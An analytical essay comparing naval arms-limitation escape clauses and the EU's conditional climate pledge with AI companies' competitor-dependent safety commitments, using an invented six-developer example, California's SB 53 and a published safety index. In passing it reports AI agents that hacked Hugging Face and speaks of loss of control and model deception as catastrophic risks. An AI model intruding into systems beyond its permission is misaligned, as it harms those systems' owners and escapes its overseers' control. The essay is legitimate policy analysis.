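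Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information was a threat to American security. Britain instead stated in its formal notice, summarized in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, that it would treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

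The reports about Japan's ships were correct, even though Japan's logic was sound. Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937. British and American experts expected the new Japanese ships to displace at least 43,000 tons, and Yamato came to more than 60,000, with 18-inch guns. If the members had insisted on proof, they would have stayed at 35,000 tons while the outsider built a ship nearly twice as large. But a rule that treats an outsider's silence as evidence that it is exceeding the limit also releases the members when a secretive outsider has not exceeded it.

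On June 30, 1938, the three members raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Hansard (1938) records that Britain had wanted a lower figure, but that 45,000 was the lowest the three could agree on. In March, Hull had wanted no upper limit. The consultation therefore preserved a ceiling, but at a level that suited the member that wanted the largest ships. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day.

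Not all the members used the new freedom. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, partly because its dockyards could not take much larger ships. France planned to remain at 35,000 unless a European country other than Britain went higher, according to Papers Past's *New Battleships*. France was counting only nearby navies when it limited itself, so it did not change its plans even though Japan's ships had legally freed it to build larger ones.

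Duff Cooper, who succeeded Hoare as navy minister, had defended the escape clauses in July 1937. He argued that a country in real difficulty should have a lawful way out, with notice and delay, so that it would not have to invent an excuse and break the treaty (Hansard, 1937). His opponent A. V. Alexander replied that the treaty had so many ways out that it was nearly worthless. Both were partly right, because Article 25 slowed the members down and made them explain themselves, but it could not hold the limit in place with Japan outside the treaty.

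Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that limits are vulnerable if they do not cover every relevant country and type of weapon. Ignoring the outsider would not have solved that problem, because the members' smaller ships would have had to face its larger ones.

### The European Union's 20 and 30 percent

In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut emissions to at least 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise this to a 30 percent cut as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

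That is an unconditional promise beneath a conditional one. If u is the unconditional cut and c the conditional one, the EU owed u until the conditions were met and c afterward. With u at 20% and c at 30%, an unhelpful country could take away at most the extra 10 percentage points. The EU also put the lower promise into law. In 2009, it set a cap for power stations and factories and national targets for most other emissions, so work could start without waiting for Copenhagen.

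Many countries counted, and there was no fixed list of them. In January 2009, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the developed group include all members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the industrialized countries already listed in the UN climate convention. It wanted this group as a whole to cut emissions by 30 percent, and developing countries together to keep theirs 15 to 30 percent below the level they would otherwise reach. The Commission also suggested comparing developed countries' efforts by income per person, emissions per unit of economic output, past trends in emissions, and population growth.

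The EU itself judged whether other countries' offers were good enough, and even satisfactory offers would not have raised its target automatically. Under its 2009 emissions trading law, the EU first had to sign an international agreement requiring cuts of more than 20 percent. The Commission would then report within three months, and the European Parliament and the member governments would have to pass new legislation.

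The Copenhagen conference did not produce such an agreement. It only took note of a political accord under which countries listed their own pledges. The United States offered to cut emissions 17 percent from their 2005 level, which would put them only about 4 percent below 1990, and the Senate never passed the climate bill behind the offer. Japan offered a 25 percent cut from 1990, but only if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement. China and India promised to reduce emissions per unit of output, which still allowed their total emissions to grow. Together, the developed countries' pledges amounted to a cut of less than 20 percent from 1990.

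Japan's 25 percent pledge depended on the major economies and the EU's 30 percent pledge depended on countries such as Japan, so each could point to the other's hesitation. The EU's extra 10 points were also a modest reward for other countries. They amounted to roughly 0.56 billion tonnes a year, about 8 percent of American emissions, which was unlikely to change many votes in the Senate.

In May 2010, the Commission concluded that the conditions for moving to 30 percent had not been met. It also found that the recession had made cuts cheaper. The estimated yearly cost of the 20 percent target in 2020 had fallen from €70 billion to €48 billion, and 30 percent would now cost about €81 billion. That summer, the British, French and German environment ministers argued for moving to 30 percent anyway, but the EU never did.

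The lower promise remained in force, but it was not very demanding. The recession had already brought EU emissions to about 17 percent below their 1990 level by 2009, the year of the conference. They were about a quarter below that level in 2019 and more than 30 percent below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and grounded planes. An unconditional promise protects against unhelpful outsiders only to the extent that it requires something its maker would not have done anyway.

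### An outsider's effect on each agreement

Japan alone was enough to loosen the tonnage limit for every member, because any oversized ship could trigger Article 25. The EU's condition required adequate effort across a wide range of countries, which meant many governments could fall short, but none of them could push the EU's commitment below 20 percent.

The gun limit was closer to the EU's pledge than to Article 25, because it combined a strict, conditional limit of 14 inches with a weaker fallback of 16. But the 16-inch limit was also conditional, since Article 25 let members exceed it too. The American notice in 1938 covered guns as well as tonnage, and the maximum stayed at 16 inches only because of a new agreement. Among AI companies, Anthropic comes nearest to the EU's arrangement, because it promises some protections whatever its competitors do and keeps other measures as recommendations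 for the whole industry.

These agreements are an imperfect comparison for AI companies because the parties were states. Britain could pass a law empowering officials to enter private shipyards, and the EU could fine companies that exceeded their emissions allowances. An AI company cannot inspect a competitor, can rewrite its own policy, and may face an antitrust suit if it agrees with others to slow down.

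Warships are also much easier to measure than AI safeguards, because a battleship has a weight and a gun caliber and takes years to build. Even so, Japan hid the size of Yamato, and Wright notes that Germany and Italy did not feel bound by limits they had accepted, while their critics lacked solid evidence of cheating. AI models also develop faster, so a three-month consultation, which was short compared with the time it took to build a battleship, would use up half of a six-month lead in AI.

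Emissions are even easier to compare, because developed countries publish yearly inventories. The difficulty was deciding what was fair. The American offer looked similar to the EU's 20 percent cut when measured from 2005, but far smaller when measured from 1990. AI developers have no common inventory of safeguards, so they would have to argue about which safeguards each one has as well as what is fair.

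A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the EU's 20 percent cut helped even when others did little. The naval powers had more reason than the EU to watch outsiders, because a battleship's value depends on the ships it may have to fight. In AI, loss of control is more like emissions, while the value of safeguards against misuse depends more on what outsiders do.

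## The same rivals under each clause

A single navy outside the London treaties could loosen the limits for all the signatories, while no single country could push the EU's promise below 20 percent. The AI companies' commitments also differ in how much one outsider can affect them, and the differences are easier to see when each text is applied to the same rivals.

Suppose there are six developers. Their safeguards score between 0 and 10, and all the numbers are invented.

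| Developer | Description | Safeguards | Months behind Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Careful American leader | 7 | 0 |
| Alder | Careful American leader | 8 | 1 |
| Elm | Careless American leader | 4 | 2 |
| Fir | Chinese follower | 2 | 8 |
| Hazel | Publisher of open-weight models | 1 | 12 |
| Juniper | Small laboratory | 0 | 24 |

Oak's newest model needs safeguards that score 7, and a rival counts as careful if its own safeguards score 7 or more. Oak reached OpenAI's High threshold 10 months ago, so Alder, Elm and Fir have reached it too, and Hazel is two months away. Oak has also just built a model that is "highly capable" in Anthropic's sense. Alder and Elm will have one within two months, which counts as "soon". The example generously assumes that everyone has good evidence about everyone else.

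Turning the texts into numbers requires two more assumptions. The first is that Anthropic's unconditional protections are worth 3 points. The second is that OpenAI's condition about overall risk lets Oak drop to the level of the least careful rival whose model is about as good as its own. If all such rivals are careful, Oak can go no lower than 6.

Oak now adopts each text in turn.

| Text | Rivals that count | Is it triggered? | Lowest level open to Oak |
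|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release clause | Alder, Elm, Fir | Yes, by Elm or Fir | About 4 |
| Anthropic's footnote of 2024, since replaced | Alder, Elm, Fir, Hazel | Yes, by Elm, Fir or Hazel | No minimum |
| Anthropic's Appendix A | Alder, Elm | No duty to delay, because of Elm | 3 |
| Google DeepMind's reservation of February 2025, since dropped | Alder, Elm, Fir | Yes, by Elm or Fir | No minimum |
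| Meta's main standard since April 2026 | None | Rivals can't trigger it | 7 |
| Amodei's agreement among democracies, a proposal | Alder, Elm | Only if the companies agree | Whatever they agree |

Removing Fir would not change the last column. Oak could still fall just as far under every text, because Elm is more capable than Fir and careless enough to trigger the same clauses. In this example, a company that blamed China for its weak safeguards would be blaming the wrong rival.

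Juniper doesn't count under any of the clauses, although it has the worst safeguards. Hazel counts only under Anthropic's old footnote, which covered developers that were about to cross a threshold as well as those that had crossed it.

### Changing one fact at a time

Three changes to the example, each made separately to the original six developers, show which facts matter. In the first, Fir catches up with Oak but stays careless. In the second, Elm raises its safeguards to 8. In the third, Oak and Alder sign a pledge, Elm refuses, and only signatories count.

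| Lowest level open to Oak | At the start | Fir catches up | Elm reforms | Only signatories count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release clause | About 4 | About 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Anthropic's 2024 footnote | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | 7 |
| Anthropic's Appendix A | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 reservation | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | 7 |
| Meta's main standard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

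All three changes affect what OpenAI's clause allows. When Fir catches up, its model becomes a close substitute for Oak's, so Oak can fall almost to Fir's level. When Elm reforms, the only careless rival left is eight months behind, too far for its model to be a close substitute.

Under Appendix A, Elm's conduct affects what Oak must do, but Fir's at first does not. Because Elm is careless, Oak already has no duty to delay, so a second careless rival changes nothing. When Elm reforms, both of Oak's close competitors are careful, and Oak has to match them. On the stricter reading of the policy, that means raising its own safeguards from 7 to 8.

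If Elm reforms and Fir then catches up, Oak's obligation falls from 8 back to 3 under Appendix A and from 6 to about 2 under OpenAI's clause. Fir matters a great deal once no careless American company is at the front, and the American companies are the ones that can bring that about.

Amodei's agreement isn't in the table because he has not proposed a level of safeguards. Elm's reform would make an agreement easier to reach. If Fir caught up, the members would lose customers and might become less willing to keep their commitments, but the plan would not release them from those commitments.

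Counting only signatories gives the best result for every text, mainly because Elm stayed out. If Elm had signed without improving its safeguards, Oak could again have fallen to about 4 under OpenAI's clause and to 3 under Appendix A. A pledge that counts only its signatories as rivals therefore needs an entry standard and a way to expel members.

### When an outsider sets everyone's floor

An outsider can lower what every member of a group owes if each member's commitment meets four conditions:

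- The outsider counts as a rival.
- Its models are capable enough to pass whatever test the commitment uses.
- One careless rival is enough.
- Nothing limits how far the member's safeguards may then fall.

Anthropic's 2024 footnote and Google DeepMind's 2025 reservation met all four, at least for a capable outsider, but both companies have since removed them. Most of the texts now in force fail at least one.

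Amodei's agreement breaks the first condition for Fir and any other developer outside the democracies, but not for Elm, which is eligible to join. Elm could still hold up the whole plan by refusing to join. Meta's main standard breaks the first condition for everyone, because it compares a model with a world that has no general-purpose AI.

Under Appendix A, the second condition doesn't hold for most outsiders, since few developers will soon have a model that can automate AI research. The fourth doesn't hold either, because Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do. An outsider that meets the high bar can remove Oak's duty to delay but can't push Oak below 3.

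OpenAI's clause meets the first three conditions and only partly breaks the fourth, because the minimum it sets moves with the rival's score. If a careless rival's score fell from 2 to 0, the minimum for Oak and everyone else with the same clause could also fall by 2.

No company's release clause breaks the third condition. A rule that required most of the capable rivals to be careless would not have helped Oak much, because Elm and Fir outnumber Alder. Requiring all of them to be careless would have kept Oak at 7 for as long as Alder behaved well. The argument against requiring all of them is that one company's care does not make a careless company's model less available to attackers.

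One rule in force still meets all four conditions, within a narrow field. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than a downloadable model. If Hazel caught up and pulled slightly ahead, those requirements would not apply even to Oak's newest model, though the Code's other requirements still would.

### Naming rivals or testing them

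A named list is the easiest class to apply. If Oak's policy lists Alder and Elm, nobody has to test a model or estimate a budget to know who counts. But the list goes out of date as soon as Fir catches up, and Oak then has to decide whether to add Fir when the answer affects Oak's business. Naming competitors also increases the antitrust risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, shows how much judgment goes into choosing which companies to list. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, started with a public ranking of models on April 11, 2026. It then considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. DeepSeek released a new model,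 V4, after the cutoff.

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, and it also applies to companies nobody had heard of when the policy was written. But someone has to test the models, and a rival's best one may be secret.

A fixed threshold also adds more developers to the class each year. If the gaps between the six stay the same, Hazel will reach the High threshold in two months and Juniper in 14. Oak's class will then include a developer with no safeguards, and the release clause will hardly ever close. Oak could instead use a relative threshold and count only rivals within three months of the leader. That would limit the class to Alder and Elm, but Oak would never count Fir and Hazel, even once they built models as dangerous as today's best.

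### A class too narrow to matter

If only members of a pledge count as rivals, it is easy to check which companies count, and a careless company outside the pledge doesn't release members from their commitments. The danger is that only the careful companies will join.

Suppose the yearly chance of losing control of a model is 1 percent each at Oak and Alder, 6 percent at Elm, 4 percent at Fir and 3 percent at Hazel. Juniper's models are too weak to matter. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is about 14.2 percent. A pledge that halves the risk at Oak and Alder would reduce the total to 13.3 percent. If Elm joined instead and cut its risk to 1 percent, the current level at Oak and Alder, the total would be 9.6 percent.

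So Oak and Alder would do more good by persuading Elm to join than by making already strong safeguards twice as good. A weaker standard that Elm would accept may do more good than a strict one that it refuses. This is less true of misuse, where an attacker who fails with one model can try the next.

A class of rivals can also be too wide. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other in 2026, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None promised to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. When the condition covers that many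 companies and nobody is assigned to judge whether it has been met, a careful company may wait forever.

A company can use different classes of rivals for different clauses. Anthropic already uses a narrow class for its duty to match careful rivals and a wide one for its duty to copy a better safeguard. That is sensible, because widening the class can only loosen the first duty and strengthen the second.

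### SB 53's compute and revenue tests

A pledge could also borrow a definition from the law. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), and has two tests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives the wording:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *frontier developer* has trained such a model or started to.
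- A *large frontier developer* also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a safety framework, but they must report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model.

Companies and courts already have a reason to work out what these terms mean, which would leave less work for the people drafting a pledge. The tests are objective in principle, but developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

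The class may be very small. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute, relies on Epoch AI's estimates. In May 2026, Epoch tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those figures, a pledge borrowing California's definition would count two companies and leave out Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The true number was probably higher, because Epoch counts only the models it can estimate, and newer models have probably crossed the line since.

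Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Suppose Oak's newest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms each year cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third. Fir, eight months behind, needs about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to match that model, so it meets the compute test. Hazel, 12 months behind, needs exactly 10²⁶, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so Hazel could publish a model as capable as Oak's without being a frontier developer.

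The revenue test could also exclude Hazel, which may earn little because it gives its models away, and a government laboratory, which may earn nothing. A small firm that removes the safeguards from someone else's frontier model probably falls outside the definition too, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used.

The legislature knowingly chose a narrow class. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. They also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks that require more legislation.

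In the EU, by contrast, the strictest obligations start at 10²⁵ operations, but the AI Office can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. This power makes it easier to include a developer such as Hazel, though companies will find it harder to know in advance whether they will be covered.

California's definitions may change soon. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter, though any change would need new legislation. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California still has to make.

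The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. New York's ended up with the same two tests. But Congress could override all three laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, and would instead set federal rules on catastrophic risk for large developers.

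Under SB 53, a model's providing information doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the public can already get similar information from a source other than a foundation model, which is a broad, adaptable AI model. Oak can therefore cite a textbook to show that information is already available, but not Elm's chatbot. Because a careless competitor can't make Oak's model look safer under this rule, the rule sets a fixed baseline of the kind Meta adopted seven months later. It is worth copying even for a company that dislikes the law's definition of a frontier developer.

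### Who could decide that safeguards are comparable

All the scores so far were assumed. In practice, someone has to decide that Elm deserves a 4. Under most of the texts Oak makes that decision, and Oak gains from a low score.

SB 53 makes it slightly easier for Oak to do this honestly. A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. So Oak can put some trust in what Alder and Elm publish, though they can leave out trade secrets and details that affect security.

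The state receives more information than competitors do. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office could use them to compare companies, but the law doesn't require it to.

SB 53 may also miss the events that matter most to a release clause. California officials concluded that the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires a report when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model's deception clearly raises catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurts nobody can meet neither condition and still be strong evidence of poor safeguards. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen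 the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A federal body is better placed to compare models directly. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It has also tested DeepSeek's published models. But the American companies' agreements are voluntary, and a Chinese developer would have reason to distrust a low score from a U.S. agency.

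Independent auditors would have less of a national interest. Illinois requires them, but California and New York removed the requirement from their bills before passing them, and ask companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

FAR.AI has tried to compare companies' safeguards on a common scale without access to their internal records. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The testers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up, while Google's and xAI's did not.

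Cost is a good measure for a release clause because it applies to any kind of safeguard against misuse. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up only of defenses that some developers already use, so a competitor would find it hard to object that the standard is impractical. But these tests don't measure how well a company protects its weights from theft or whether it could lose control of a model.

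Even a fair auditor makes mistakes, and they matter more when a clause covers more rivals. Suppose an auditor wrongly fails a careful rival 10 percent of the time. With two careful rivals, the chance that it wrongly fails at least one is 19 percent. With five, the chance is 41 percent, and a release clause that needs only one careless rival would be triggered that often even though all five are careful. Requiring a rival to fail a second, independent test before any release would reduce the error for each rival to 1 percent, and the chance for five rivals to about 5 percent.

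### What the published ratings can and can't show

The best-known rating that covers American, Chinese and European developers together is the AI Safety Index. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, news reports, test results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best. The experts could decide how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

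| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Current harms | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− | No |
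| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The three failing companies are from three continents. An American company ranks below two Chinese ones, which supports the point that Elm may matter more than Fir.

These grades alone could not determine whether a release clause is triggered. Suppose OpenAI treated a rival's safeguards as comparable if the rival's overall score was within one point of its own. Meta would pass by 0.04 points and five companies would fail. With a half-point limit, Meta would fail too. Under either limit, xAI alone could trigger the clause if its models were capable enough. If only the top three companies counted, all would pass and none would trigger the clause.

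The ranking also depends on which column a company chooses, so a rival could honestly call xAI either more or less careful than Alibaba. xAI has a better grade than all three Chinese companies for its safety framework, but a worse one for current harms. The current harms grade is based largely on safety tests of the models and on how well safeguards resist attack.

Much of the overall score has little to do with safeguards. The indicators include whistleblower policies, military contracts, lobbying, and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These are reasonable criteria for judging a company, but Oak can't use them to determine whether an attacker could get the same help from Elm.

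A low grade can reflect secrecy as well as carelessness. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much a company invests in protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The four companies that didn't answer the questionnaire are among the five lowest in the table, and some of them may have better safeguards than outsiders know.

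Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates published safety frameworks, so its ratings cover what companies promise but not whether they keep those promises. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades, so agreement between the two isn't strong confirmation. CSIS cites Project Midas's Seoul commitment tracker, which gave Anthropic a B− and other leading companies a C or worse.

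The index is more useful as a warning about the clauses themselves. Its reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of moving the goalposts by weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause, in some cases making them depend on competitors. So the companies with the highest grades, which a best-practice clause would have others copy, have also made their own promises the most conditional.

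The rating also comes out just twice a year, and its evidence goes out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the Hugging Face hack became public, before OpenAI released Astra, and before Anthropic postponed its next training run. A clause that takes effect or lapses depending on a rival's current safeguards would need results within weeks, probably from someone with access to the rival's unreleased models.
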